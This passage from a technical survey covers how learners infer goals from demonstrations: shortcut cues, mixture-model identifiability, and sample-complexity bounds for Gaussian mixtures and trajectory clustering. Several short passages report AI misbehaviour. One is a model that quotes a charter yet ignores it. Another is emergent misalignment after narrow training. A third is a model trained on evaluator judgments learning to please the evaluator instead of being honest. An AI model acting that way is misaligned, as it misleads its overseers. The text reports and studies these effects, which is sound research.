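where training adjusts the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the fixed numbers $a$ and $b$ measure how prominently the network's input represents each cue. Each training step changes $w_1$ in proportion to $a$ and $w_2$ in proportion to $b$. If both weights start at zero, the cues end up contributing to the score in the ratio $a^2$ to $b^2$. A cue that is twice as prominent therefore supplies four fifths of the score, and when the cues later disagree the network follows it, although nothing in the data ever favoured it.

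Which cues are prominent depends on the details of the setup. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, preferring colour to shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that agents trained to seek one of 12 coloured shapes tended to prefer shape to colour. Both teams used mazes and similar image-processing networks, so a general rule such as "networks prefer shape" doesn't reliably predict what a particular system will do.

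Brown and Young also trained agents on two goals in succession. They tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, nearly all of which the agents had never had to choose between. The choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted an agent's preference in about 90% of held-out pairs. Features of the first goal kept their value after the second stage of training, and they could also block new learning. For example, if an agent learns to seek red crosses and then red diamonds, it comes to value red even more, and it values diamonds less than it would if the two goals had shared no features. The calculation above suggests that this happens because, once red is enough to earn the reward, the agent makes few errors from which it could learn about shape. Brown and Young used this idea to build a method that simulates how a few such values change during training and predicts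 the agent's later choices from its training history.

The agent also seems to associate a tag with a tool only if using that tool earns rewards in training. When Yang and colleagues put code-like tags on the mathematics problems, the agent did not learn to run code whenever it saw a tag. Its accuracy on those problems had barely improved, whereas its accuracy on the factual questions had risen from about 45% to 75%. The tag's meaning matters too, since code-like tags on the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 percentage points.

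If a model has already learned from other data, that earlier training may determine which of the two goals it learns from the demonstrations. The three $\pi$ models started from the same vision-language model and ended with the same demonstrations, but their robot training in between differed. By the end of that training, only $\pi_{0.5}$ still directed its attention to a named object after the object had moved. Earlier training usually influences the learned goal by accident, but Baines and colleagues used midtraining to do so deliberately. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that behave badly on many topics after training on a narrow set of examples. The models' internal activity on the test questions before that training predicted how badly they would do on each question afterwards.

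The final training method can undo much of the effect of such preparation. In a variant of the dispatcher experiment, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model then learned an ambiguous task by imitating demonstrations, but by only 8 points when it learned the same task from rewards. Versions of the model that reasoned in writing before answering sometimes quoted the charter and still picked the cheapest crew.

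### Whether more data removes the problem

Even a large data set of real demonstrations can lack the cases where two goals differ. The robot data set Open X-Embodiment contains over a million recorded episodes. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three models trained on it to put a spoon on a towel, and all three consistently went to pick up a can of coke. The spoon and coke tasks come from different parts of the data set. These parts were recorded in different laboratories, each with its own scenes, camera angles and tasks, so a model can often infer the likely tasks from the background.

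Xing and colleagues analyse a simplified case with two equally large parts that share no tasks and no camera angles. Within each part, every task is equally likely from every angle. They measure how much the angle reveals about the task on a scale from 0 to 1, and the result is

$$\frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ is the total variety of tasks and angles within the two parts, in bits. With one task and one angle in each part, $C$ is 0 and the angle reveals the task completely. With four equally common tasks and angles in each, $C$ is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3. The number of episodes does not appear in the formula at all. Even the greater variety leaves a rival standing, because a model can still use the angle to decide which four tasks are possible and read the instruction only to choose among those. Ruling that out takes some overlap, such as the same camera angle in both parts.

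Pretraining on more data has had mixed results. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their test with an image classifier pretrained on about 300 million images. It was far more accurate on altered photographs, but the standard deviation of its accuracy across 30 runs was 1.9 percentage points on images with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones. Baines and colleagues tried models with up to 110 billion parameters and midtraining on up to a billion tokens, and small numbers of conflicting demonstrations still had a large effect. When they left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the demonstrations, midtraining on the full charter raised the largest model's compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53%.

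In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, however, the larger Qwen2.5 models kept solving the problems even though choosing A would have earned the same reward. Scale may help when a model already has the intended skill, but it was not enough by itself. Llama 3.1-8B failed badly, while the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-7B mostly kept solving the problems.

The additions that worked most reliably were cases where the two goals call for different behaviour: coins in new places, longer episodes, cheese away from the corner. Somebody has to know the right answer in those cases, which is not always possible. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a model that is rewarded for answers an evaluator judges to be true. Even if the evaluator is right about every training question, the model may learn to predict the evaluator's verdict rather than to be honest. The two goals differ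 only on questions the evaluator would get wrong. If the same evaluator labels some of those questions for the training data, the new examples will be evidence for the wrong goal.

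## When can several goals be told apart in demonstrations that are not labelled by goal?

If some demonstrators pursued one goal and some another, their demonstrations can cover every case where the two goals differ and still leave the learner unsure. Suppose half of a company's employees count a slow service as one the customer cannot use, and mark 90% of slow-service tickets urgent. The other half disagree and mark 10% of them urgent. The company keeps all the labels but doesn't know which employees hold which view.

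The labels then come from a mixture, in which each employee labels tickets according to a hidden goal. The learner has to work out both marking rates and the share of employees behind each. Whether it can depends on which labels it knows belong together. A group is a set of demonstrations known to come from the same hidden component of the mixture, such as all the labels by one employee. The learner needs to know that one person supplied the whole group, but not what that person wanted.

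### From one ticket per employee to four

The probability that an employee labels a ticket "urgent" depends on the employee's goal. If every employee labels a single slow-service ticket, half of the labels are "urgent". The result would be the same if every employee marked such tickets urgent half the time, so we could not tell that there are two views even if a million more employees labelled one ticket each.

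With two tickets each, an employee with marking rate $p$ marks both urgent with probability $p^2$. Across all employees, the probability is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1^2) = 0.41,$$

compared with 0.25 if everyone had a rate of 0.5. The learner can now tell that employees differ, but not how. If 60% of them had a rate of about 0.827 and 40% a rate of about 0.010, every pair of labels would be exactly as probable as before. In fact, some pair of rates fits any split in which the employees with the higher rate make up between 39% and 61% of the total.

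A third ticket separates the two populations:

| Urgent labels out of three | Half at 0.9, half at 0.1 | 60% at 0.827, 40% at 0.010 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36.5% | 33.9% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 21.3% |
| 1 | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| 0 | 36.5% | 39.1% |

If the learner knows that there are at most two rates, it can calculate them. Let $m_j$ be the probability that $j$ tickets from one employee are all urgent, so that $m_1 = 0.5$, $m_2 = 0.41$ and $m_3 = 0.365$. Any two rates are the solutions of some equation $p^2 = ap - b$. Averaging this equation over all employees, and averaging it again after multiplying by $p$, gives

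$$m_2 = a\,m_1 - b \quad\text{and}\quad m_3 = a\,m_2 - b\,m_1.$$

Here $a = 1$ and $b = 0.09$, so the equation is $p^2 = p - 0.09$, and its solutions are 0.9 and 0.1. Since the overall average is 0.5, half of the employees must have each rate.

Three tickets still don't rule out a population with three rates. If 32% of employees always marked slow-service tickets urgent, 36% did so half the time and 32% never did, every result in the middle column of the table would be the same. A fourth ticket distinguishes this population from the original, because the chance of four urgent labels is 34.3% here and 32.8% in the original.

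### Thresholds for any kind of data

The same thresholds apply far beyond coins. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, consider $m$ components $\mu_1, \ldots, \mu_m$ with shares $w_1, \ldots, w_m$. The components can be distributions over labels, words, measurements or anything else. Observations within a group are independent draws from one component, so a group of $n$ has the distribution

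$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, \mu_i^{\times n},$$

where $\mu_i^{\times n}$ means $n$ independent draws from $\mu_i$. They prove that groups of $2m-1$ are enough to identify the mixture among all those with at most $m$ components. Vandermeulen and Scott (2016), in *An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models*, add that groups of $2m$ exclude every other mixture, however many components it has. They also show that smaller groups are enough when the components meet certain conditions:

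| Condition on the $m$ components | Group size that excludes rivals with at most $m$ components | Group size that excludes all rivals |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2m-1$ | $2m$ |
| Linearly independent | 3 | 4 |
| Jointly irreducible | 2 | 2 |

Components are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights. Three or more marking rates for a single kind of ticket always fail this test. For example, 0.5 is halfway between 0.9 and 0.1. The condition is easier to meet when employees label a random selection of all tickets. Any three different yes-or-no rules then satisfy it if employees make random errors at the same rate, below one half, under each rule. In that case, three tickets per employee are enough instead of five. Four rules can fail the test because, with only two kinds of ticket, an equal mixture of "both urgent" and "neither urgent" gives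 the same distribution for a single label as an equal mixture of "only the first" and "only the second".

Joint irreducibility is stricter. It requires that a weighted sum of the components be a probability distribution only if no weight is negative. This holds, for instance, when each component sometimes produces an observation that no other can. Employees who never made mistakes would meet the condition, because half would mark every slow-service ticket urgent and the other half none. Each employee's two labels would always agree, which is possible only if every rate is 0 or 1, so groups of two would be enough to exclude all rivals. With occasional errors, these two goals require groups of four.

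Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022), in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, cover the cases between no condition and full linear independence. If every set of $k$ components is linearly independent, groups of $n$ identify the mixture among those with at most $m$ components when

$$(k-1)\,n \ge 2m-1.$$

With ten goals and yes-or-no labels on one kind of ticket, $k$ is 2 and each employee has to label 19 tickets. If employees choose among four priority levels instead, $k$ can be 4, in which case seven tickets each are enough. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher prove that probabilities picked at random almost surely have this much independence. However, people's goals are not random, and the probabilities of two of the four levels might always rise and fall together.

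### Why smaller groups can fail

To prove the first threshold, Vandermeulen and Scott suppose that two different mixtures, each with at most $m$ components, give groups of $2m-1$ the same distribution. They remove whatever the mixtures share and subtract one from the other. This leaves a weighted sum of at most $2m$ different components, each repeated $2m-1$ times, that equals zero. They then show that any $2m$ different distributions are linearly independent when each is repeated this many times, so the sum cannot be zero and two such mixtures cannot exist.

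For coins, the reason is that the probabilities for $n$ labels depend only on the powers of $p$ up to $p^n$, so each rate $p$ corresponds to a list of $n+1$ numbers, $(1, p, p^2, \ldots, p^n)$. The lists for $2m$ different rates are linearly independent if they have at least $2m$ entries, that is, if $n$ is at least $2m-1$.

If $n = 2m-2$, each list has only $2m-1$ entries, so some weighted sum of the $2m$ lists must be zero. Moving the negative terms to the other side and rescaling produces two different mixtures, each with $m$ components, that no number of groups can distinguish. The rates 0.010, 0.1, 0.827 and 0.9 are an example with $m = 2$. Vandermeulen and Scott show that the same failure occurs for any data with at least two possible outcomes, by blending two distributions in $2m$ different proportions.

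A different argument explains why $2m$ observations exclude all rivals. In the coin example, consider the quantity

$$(p-0.9)^2\,(p-0.1)^2.$$

This quantity contains no power of $p$ above the fourth, so groups of four determine its average over all employees. That average is zero in the original population. The quantity is never negative, so its average is zero in another population only if every employee there also has a rate of 0.9 or 0.1.

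This stronger result is useful because a company seldom knows in advance how many goals its employees have. If a mixture of $m$ goals exactly reproduces the distribution of groups of at least $2m$ demonstrations, no other mixture does. With finitely many groups the match is only approximate, and separating similar goals can take a great many groups. The learner also has to use the whole group. Vandermeulen and Scott point out that some popular algorithms break each group into pairs or triples and suggest that this may severely limit what can be learned.

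### When every employee answers the same questions

The theorems so far assume that all observations in a group have the same distribution. This fails if a company gives every employee the same list of tickets and some tickets are more likely than others to be labelled urgent. Tahmasebi, Motahari and Maddah-Ali (2018) analyse this case for $K$ components in *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures*. They call a question strongly separable if no two components give any answer the same probability, and weakly separable if this holds for at least one answer. Assuming that answers are independent within a component, they prove that $2K-1$ strongly separable questions are always enough to identify the mixture, that fewer can fail, and that $2K$ weakly separable questions are also enough. For yes-or-no questions, the two kinds of separability are the same.

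With $M$ possible answers to each question, an earlier theorem requires only $2\lceil \log_M K \rceil + 1$ questions, or 9 instead of 19 for ten goals and yes-or-no answers, but it allows exceptions. The exceptions have zero volume among all possible sets of probabilities, so they would hardly matter if the probabilities were random. But they include questions that every component answers alike. Tahmasebi and colleagues note that such questions are common in population genetics, where most measured variables have the same distribution in every subpopulation. Such questions are just as common with near rivals, which by definition agree on most tickets.

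The intended rule and the keyword rule disagree on 2% of tickets. A list must contain three of these disputed tickets to guarantee that the mixture can be identified, and a random list needs 150 tickets to contain three on average. If the company instead sends each employee three random tickets, the mixture is still identifiable by Vandermeulen and Scott's theorem, but only about eight employees in a million would receive three disputed tickets.

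A third rule adds a difficulty because no single ticket can have a different probability of being labelled urgent under each rule. If every employee makes errors on 10% of tickets, that probability is always either 90% or 10%. A pair of tickets can distinguish all three rules if one rule marks both tickets urgent, another marks only the first, and the third marks neither. The probability that both are labelled urgent is then 81%, 9% or 1%, respectively. Each such pair counts as one weakly separable question, so six pairs are enough for the three rules.

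### Trajectories from people with different rewards

A recorded trajectory is a natural group because one demonstrator made all the choices in it. However, its steps aren't independent, since each begins where the last one ended. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) extends the theory to such dependent steps. In its model, each demonstrator has one of $K$ reward functions and one of $H$ temperatures, which set how randomly they choose actions. Every reward can occur with every temperature, so the mixture has $KH$ components.

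Zhu and colleagues prove that trajectories of

$$T \ge 2KHS - 1$$

actions determine the rewards, the temperatures and the share of each combination, where $S$ is the number of states. The learner must know the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the distribution of starting states. It must be possible to get from every state to every other, and every combination of reward and temperature must actually occur. Rewards must be weighted sums of known features, scaled to a standard size and averaging zero over the actions in each state.

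These last requirements remove the ambiguities of scale and potential shaping by fixing one representative from each set of equivalent rewards. In the earlier commuting example, an employee who likes the bus and one who likes the north office are therefore in the same class.

Zhu and colleagues tested their estimation method on simulated demonstrators in a grid of 80 cells. Half the demonstrators wanted to reach one corner and half the opposite corner. Within each half, some chose fairly consistently and others more randomly, so there were four components. The table gives averages over 50 simulated data sets. Classification agreement measures how well the method assigned new trajectories to the four components, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. A reward error of 0 means the method recovered the rewards perfectly.

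| Actions per trajectory | Agreement with 50 trajectories | Agreement with 300 | Reward error with 50 trajectories | Reward error with 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 500 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

More trajectories of ten actions improve the estimates of the rewards, because all the demonstrators share the same few rewards. They hardly improve classification, because each trajectory has only ten actions and may fit several components about equally well. A company that wants to know which goals its employees have can collect demonstrations from more employees, but it needs more demonstrations from each employee to find out who has which goal.

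The theorem requires 639 actions per trajectory in this setting, but the method recovered the rewards fairly well from 50. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the task was simple, with two opposite targets and four features. A third target made the results less reliable. With 300 trajectories, the average reward error was 0.07 at 100 actions but 0.16 at 1,000. The errors at 1,000 actions also varied widely between data sets, which suggests that the search for the best fit sometimes stopped at a poor solution.

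Ignoring differences in temperature causes larger errors. Zhu and colleagues also fitted a model with four rewards and one shared temperature to trajectories generated from two rewards and two temperatures. With 1,000 actions per trajectory, agreement was 0.50 instead of 0.97, and the reward error was 0.71 instead of 0.02. With only one temperature, the model can represent careful and careless pursuit of the same goal only as pursuit of different goals. When the numbers of rewards and temperatures were unknown, selecting them with a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters gave the correct numbers of both in at least 90% of data sets, again with 300 trajectories of 1,000 actions.

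Zhu and colleagues then applied the method to 140 autumn migrations by 79 white storks. The best model had four rewards and three temperatures. Younger birds were more likely to belong to a class that heads south-west, and older birds to one that stays in the north. Because the map had 7,893 cells, the theorem would require 189,431 daily steps per migration, or more than 500 years. The recorded migrations averaged about 74 steps. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the classes are real, although they may be, particularly as the rewards depended on only five features. The classes also can't be checked against the birds' actual goals, which are unknown, whereas the goals in the simulations were known.

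### Known demonstrators and hidden actions

Knowing who made each demonstration can also help when the learner can't see the demonstrators' actions, as with many videos. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) studies this case. Suppose a television shows each of two channels half the time. The viewer may be choosing equally often between two buttons that always work. Or the viewer may be choosing equally often, but each button brings up its own channel only three times in four and the other channel otherwise. With recordings of only one viewer, the learner can't tell which explanation is right.

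If different viewers get different results from the same television, their actions must be responsible, provided that a viewer's identity affects the channel in no other way. For demonstrator $e$ in situation $o$, the probability of the next observation $o'$ is

$$p(o' \mid o, e) = \sum_a p(o' \mid o, a)\,\pi_e(a \mid o),$$

where $\pi_e$ is that person's policy. The effects of the actions, $p(o' \mid o, a)$, are the same for everybody. Schur proves that the learner can recover both the effects and the policies, up to the naming of the actions, by choosing the explanation in which the effects are least spread out. This requires at least as many demonstrators as actions, linearly independent effects, and policies that are "sufficiently scattered".

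The last condition is more demanding than it sounds, because it implies that, for every action, some demonstrator never takes it in that situation. Suppose a remote control always works, and one viewer uses it on 90% of evenings and another on 20%. The least spread-out explanation is that each viewer always takes the same action, which changes the channel 90% of the time for the first viewer and 20% of the time for the second. Both inferred policies would be wrong. The noisy demonstrators in Zhu and colleagues' model can't meet the condition, because they take every action some of the time.

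Schur's result recovers people's policies, and the learner would still have to infer their goals from those. The same equation, with rules in place of actions, also describes employees who each switch between several labelling rules in their own proportions. By the same reasoning, the learner could recover the rules if the proportions differed enough, which again means that for each rule, at least one employee never follows it.

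### What independence assumes about people

Vandermeulen and Scott's theorems treat an employee's labels as independent draws from one fixed distribution, but real employees get tired, change their minds and try to be consistent. Suppose there is only one kind of employee, who marks the first slow-service ticket urgent half the time and then repeats the previous label on 82% of tickets. With two tickets each, both labels are urgent 41% of the time, both are ordinary 41%, and they differ 18%. The two goals with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same figures, so a learner that assumes independence could mistake one kind of employee's habit of repeating labels for two different goals.

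The company can detect this mistake with longer groups if it records the order of the labels. If the draws were independent, "urgent, urgent, ordinary" and "urgent, ordinary, urgent" would be equally likely, but with the habit their probabilities are 7.4% and 1.6%. Zhu and colleagues' model allows each action to depend on the current state, but it assumes that the reward and temperature stay fixed throughout a trajectory. A demonstrator who changed goals halfway would violate this assumption.

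Even if the order makes no difference, there may not be a small number of distinct goals. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher recall de Finetti's theorem, that an infinite sequence whose order never matters behaves like independent draws given some hidden quantity. That quantity can vary continuously. For example, employees might range from very strict to very lenient, and a model with two components would wrongly split them into two groups.

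The hidden component is whatever the demonstrations in a group have in common, so it may also be something other than a goal. If each employee labels tickets from a single day, and some days have outages, the learner may recover two kinds of day instead of two kinds of employee. The company can avoid this by giving every employee tickets from many days.

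## How far apart must the goals be for learning them to be affordable?

In the example of the slow-service tickets, half the employees marked 90% of them urgent and the other half marked 10%. With three tickets from each employee, a learner needs about 100 employees for a 95% chance of distinguishing this population from one in which 60% of employees have a rate of 0.827 and 40% have a rate of 0.010. If the employees disagree less, with rates of 0.55 and 0.45, three tickets each still identify the mixture. But a population with 60% of employees at about 0.541 and 40% at about 0.439 produces almost the same labels, and the learner needs about 65 million employees to tell the two apart.

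As before, only the third ticket distinguishes the two populations, and the difference it makes is proportional to the cube of the gap between the rates. The number of employees needed grows as the inverse square of that difference, and therefore as the inverse sixth power of the gap. Having each employee label more tickets requires far less data. If each labelled about 270, a learner that knew the two rates could tell which view any one employee held, with a 5% chance of error.

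*Identification of Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions* (Gordon, Jahn and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version for $k$ kinds of people who each answer $2k-1$ yes-or-no questions. If any two kinds differ by at least $\zeta$ in their probability of answering yes to each question, the number of people needed grows like $1/\zeta$ raised to a power proportional to $k$, and no method can do much better. With many kinds, some of the gaps must be small, because $k$ probabilities between 0 and 1 cannot all be more than $1/(k-1)$ apart.

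### Mixtures that match in their first moments

The best-studied mixtures consist of bell curves, or Gaussians. For example, each demonstration might be the speed at which a driver takes a certain bend. Each kind of driver has a preferred speed, and individual measurements scatter around it. One measurement per driver is enough to identify the mixture because the learner knows the shape of each component in advance.

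Kalai, Moitra and Valiant point out that statisticians had long known this, but that the classical analysis gave no bound on how fast the estimates improve, so learning even two Gaussians on a line might have required exponentially many samples.

The difficulty shows up in the moments, which are the averages of the measurements, their squares, their cubes and so on. In 1894 the statistician Karl Pearson fitted two Gaussians to measurements of crabs' foreheads by matching moments. He found two different mixtures that matched the first five, and chose the one that came closer on the sixth. Hardt and Price (2015), in *Tight Bounds for Learning a Mixture of Two Gaussians*, give a pair of this sort:

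$$F = \tfrac12 N(-1,\,1) + \tfrac12 N(1,\,2),$$

$$G \approx 0.297\,N(-1.226,\,0.610) + 0.703\,N(0.517,\,2.396).$$

Here $N(\mu, v)$ is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$. In $F$ the two kinds of driver are equally common, while in $G$ one kind is more than twice as common as the other and the preferred speeds differ from those in $F$. The first five moments of $F$ and $G$ agree up to rounding. The sixth is 203.5 for $F$ and about 211 for $G$.

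Hardt and Price then add the same random noise, with variance $\sigma^2$, to both mixtures. They prove that if two such mixtures match in their first $j$ moments, the squared Hellinger distance between the noisy versions is at most on the order of $1/\sigma^{2j+2}$. $F$ and $G$ match in their first five moments, so this distance is at most on the order of $1/\sigma^{12}$. The number of samples needed to tell the noisy versions apart reliably is inversely proportional to the distance, so any method needs at least on the order of $\sigma^{12}$ samples.

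That many measurements are also enough. Hardt and Price's algorithm recovers the means and variances of any two-Gaussian mixture on a line from its first six moments, provided neither component is very rare. The sixth power of a measurement varies by about $\sigma^6$, where $\sigma^2$ is now the variance of the whole mixture, so estimating its average to a fixed accuracy takes on the order of $\sigma^{12}$ measurements. If the overall spread doubles while the differences between the two kinds of driver stay the same, the worst-case number rises by a factor of $2^{12}$, or 4,096.

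A learner needs far fewer measurements when the two means are about as far apart as the overall spread. The number then grows only like $\sigma^2$, the same rate as for a learner that knows which kind of driver produced each measurement.

A mixture of $k$ Gaussians has $3k-1$ unknown numbers: $k$ means, $k$ variances and $k-1$ shares. Hardt and Price prove that two quite different mixtures can agree on the first $3k-2$ moments, so a learner may need on the order of $\sigma^{6k-2}$ measurements. For five components the exponent is 28, and doubling the spread $\sigma$ multiplies the number of measurements by about 270 million. Kalai and his co-authors write that the number of measurements needed is polynomial in everything except the number of Gaussians, in which it has to be exponential.

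### A separation that keeps the cost polynomial

The exponential cost arises when components overlap heavily. In the hard example that Moitra and Valiant constructed, the $k$ means lie on a line, with gaps of only about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of a component's standard deviation. Regev and Vijayaraghavan (2017), in *On Learning Mixtures of Well-Separated Gaussians*, asked how large the gaps must be for a polynomial number of samples to suffice. They considered $k$ equally common components that each spread by one unit in every direction. The answer is a separation on the order of

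$$\sqrt{\log k}.$$

If the means are at least a constant times $\sqrt{\log k}$ apart, the number of samples needed to learn the mixture is polynomial in $k$, the dimension and the accuracy. If the separation grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log k}$, some mixtures need more than polynomially many samples.

They prove the lower bound by counting. They place $k$ means at random in a space of about $\log k$ dimensions, and repeat this to get an enormous collection of mixtures. Two mixtures whose means have nearly the same low-order moments produce nearly the same data. The collection has far more mixtures than there are distinguishable lists of low-order moments, so most of its mixtures must produce nearly the same data as another mixture whose means are quite different.

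The required separation grows very slowly with the number of components, $k$. Going from ten components to a thousand raises $\sqrt{\log k}$ by a factor of only 1.7. But the theorem describes what happens as $k$ grows and doesn't specify the constant multiplying $\sqrt{\log k}$, so it gives no minimum distance for a company whose employees hold three views.

### Clusters of similar goals

The smallest gap is a crude measure of difficulty, because it matters how many components are close together. Aryan (2025), in *Pair Correlation Factor and the Sample Complexity of Gaussian Mixtures*, measures this by multiplying the distances from one mean to all the others:

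$$\mathcal{P}(\mu_m) = \prod_{n \neq m} |\mu_m - \mu_n|.$$

For equally common Gaussians on a line, all with variance 1, he proves that a sufficient number of samples grows like the inverse square of the smallest such product, divided by the square of the desired accuracy. Suppose two means are a distance $\epsilon$ apart, all the others are far away, and the learner wants an accuracy of $\epsilon/100$. The sufficient number then grows like $\epsilon^{-4}$. If three means in a row are $\epsilon$ apart, it grows like $\epsilon^{-6}$, although the smallest gap is the same. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, these powers are 10,000 and a million, each multiplied by a factor that rises steeply with the number of components. If all $k$ means are within about $\epsilon$ of each other, the bound grows like $\epsilon^{-2k}$.

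For two components, this gives a fourth power, whereas Hardt and Price found a twelfth. Aryan's learner is given the variances and the shares in advance and has to estimate only the means. Similar information should also help with human demonstrators, because fewer explanations fit the data when the learner is told how erratically each person acts.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of Separation in Finite Gaussian Mixtures*, allow unequal shares and several dimensions, though they still assume that the learner knows the components' common spread. If all $k$ components form one tight cluster with smallest gap $\Delta$, and the rarest has share $\pi_{\min}$, the error of the best-fitting mixture after $n$ samples is at most on the order of

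$$\frac{1}{\pi_{\min}\,\Delta^{2k-1}} \sqrt{\frac{d \log n}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. If the components instead form several clusters that are far apart, the size of the largest cluster replaces $k$ in the exponent. Take ten components. In a single cluster, halving the gap multiplies the number of samples in this guarantee by $2^{38}$, or about 270 billion. In five distant pairs, it multiplies the number by 64. Halving the share of the rarest component multiplies it by 4 in either case.

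The learner may not know how many components there are. If it fits too many, the error falls with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples instead of 4 times as many.

### Predicting behaviour without finding the goals

A learner that only has to predict the data avoids almost all of this. Ashtiani, Ben-David and colleagues (2017), in *Near-optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Learning of Gaussian Mixtures*, prove that about

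$$\frac{k d^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors, to find a distribution within $\varepsilon$ of a mixture of $k$ Gaussians in $d$ dimensions. The separation does not appear. If two mixtures are so alike that the data cannot distinguish them, a learner that picks the wrong one still predicts well.

The method relies on compression, meaning that a small subset of the samples, together with a few extra bits, is enough to describe a distribution close to the true one. The learner goes through all such descriptions to get a finite list of candidates, then uses fresh samples to choose among them. As with a list of candidate rules, a longer list requires few extra samples, but going through it takes exponential time. The guarantee still holds, with a larger error, when the data are only approximately a mixture of Gaussians.

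This helps anyone who wants to imitate behavior and does not need to know the goals behind it. An engineer simulating traffic on the bend needs only the right distribution of speeds, so either $F$ or $G$ will do. But designing a car to drive the way a particular passenger would like requires knowing the components.

A learner that perfectly imitates a group of people with different goals can do poorly on all of those goals. Suppose one driver cares only about speed and another only about comfort, and each demonstrates a manoeuvre that scores 1 on their own objective and 0 on the other. A third manoeuvre would score 0.9 on both, but neither driver ever performs it. A learner that copies the pooled demonstrations uses each driver's manoeuvre half the time and averages 0.5 on both objectives. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) proves that in some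 tasks with many steps, cloning the pooled data of experts who are each optimal by their own standards gives a policy that falls short on every objective by at least a third of the highest conceivable total. More data does not help, because the learner is already copying the demonstrations correctly.

The learner can do better if it knows which expert supplied each demonstration. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues train one policy per expert. They train each policy only on its own expert's data in states where two experts are seen acting differently, and on all the experts' data everywhere else. If the experts disagree in 20 of 1,000 states, the number of demonstrations needed from each expert scales with 20, and only the total across experts has to scale with 1,000. Demonstrations from one expert therefore help the learner imitate others with similar goals.

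### Sorting trajectories

Without names, the learner has to sort the demonstrations itself. Lee, Jedra and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains*, study this for $T$ trajectories of length $H$. Each comes from one of several unknown Markov chains, which are processes whose next state depends only on the current one. A demonstrator who follows a fixed policy in a fixed environment produces such a chain. Leaving aside a term for the starting states, the difficulty depends on the divergence between the two most similar chains:

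$$D = \min_{k \neq k'} \sum_s P_k(s)\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_k(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,p_{k'}(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

Chain $k$ spends a share $P_k(s)$ of its time in state $s$ and moves from there to the next state with probabilities $p_k(\cdot \mid s)$. Two chains that differ sharply in a state they rarely visit are therefore still hard to tell apart.

Lee and colleagues prove that sorting the trajectories with at most a handful of errors requires $H \times D$ to grow at least like $\log T$. The chance of misplacing any one trajectory must fall to about $1/T$, and only the evidence within that trajectory can reduce it. In the ticket example, suppose half the employees follow the intended rule, half follow the keyword rule, and everyone gets 10% of labels wrong. If the learner knows both rules, the earlier Hellinger bound gives it a 95% chance of sorting 100 employees without a mistake when each labels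 about 860 tickets. With 10,000 employees, the same bound requires about 1,430 tickets each. Adding employees makes it harder to sort them all correctly, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that extra short trajectories hardly improved classification.

When the chains are unknown, Lee and colleagues' algorithm first sorts the trajectories into rough groups by how often each transition occurs. It then estimates a chain from each group and assigns each trajectory to the chain under which it is most probable. In a simulation with three chains and ten states, its error rate came close to that of a method given the true chains. However, the algorithm's guarantee requires trajectories whose length grows at least with the square of the number of states, while the lower bound has no such requirement. Lee and colleagues think the lower bound is too optimistic because its proof assumes that the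 learner already knows the chains.

### What fast algorithms can find

Most of these sample counts don't include computing time. Regev and Vijayaraghavan's method needs few samples at a separation of $\sqrt{\log k}$, but its search for rough starting positions takes time exponential in $k$. Li and Liu (2021), in *Clustering Mixtures with Almost Optimal Separation in Polynomial Time*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm that needs only a slightly larger separation, $(\log k)^{1/2+c}$ for any constant $c > 0$. Its sample count is also polynomial, but the exponent of that polynomial grows without limit as $c$ approaches 0.

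Carpentier and Verzelen (2026), in *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures*, give evidence that a large gap is unavoidable when there are more groups than dimensions. Four clusters centred at the north, south, east and west points of a circle have the same means, variances and correlation as a single round cloud. A method that uses only those quantities cannot find the clusters. Finding them requires products of more coordinates, which are noisier. For 1,000 groups with random centres in 100 dimensions, about 100,000 observations are enough in principle at a small separation. Their bound for low-degree polynomials, a family of methods that matches the best known fast algorithms on many problems, is about a billion. Both figures leave out smaller factors. The bound does not prove that every fast algorithm fails. A well-known conjecture would have implied nearly that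 for a related class of problems, but they report that a 2026 paper disproved its standard version.

Popular methods can need far more separation than the best ones. Expectation–maximisation (EM) alternates between guessing which component each observation came from and re-estimating the components. *Is $\sqrt{d}$ Separation Necessary for Gradient EM to Learn Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) shows that for mixtures of three or more Gaussians, a version of EM that updates its estimates in small steps can take exponentially long unless the separation grows almost as fast as $\sqrt{d}$. So if EM fails, that is only weak evidence that the data are insufficient to identify the components.

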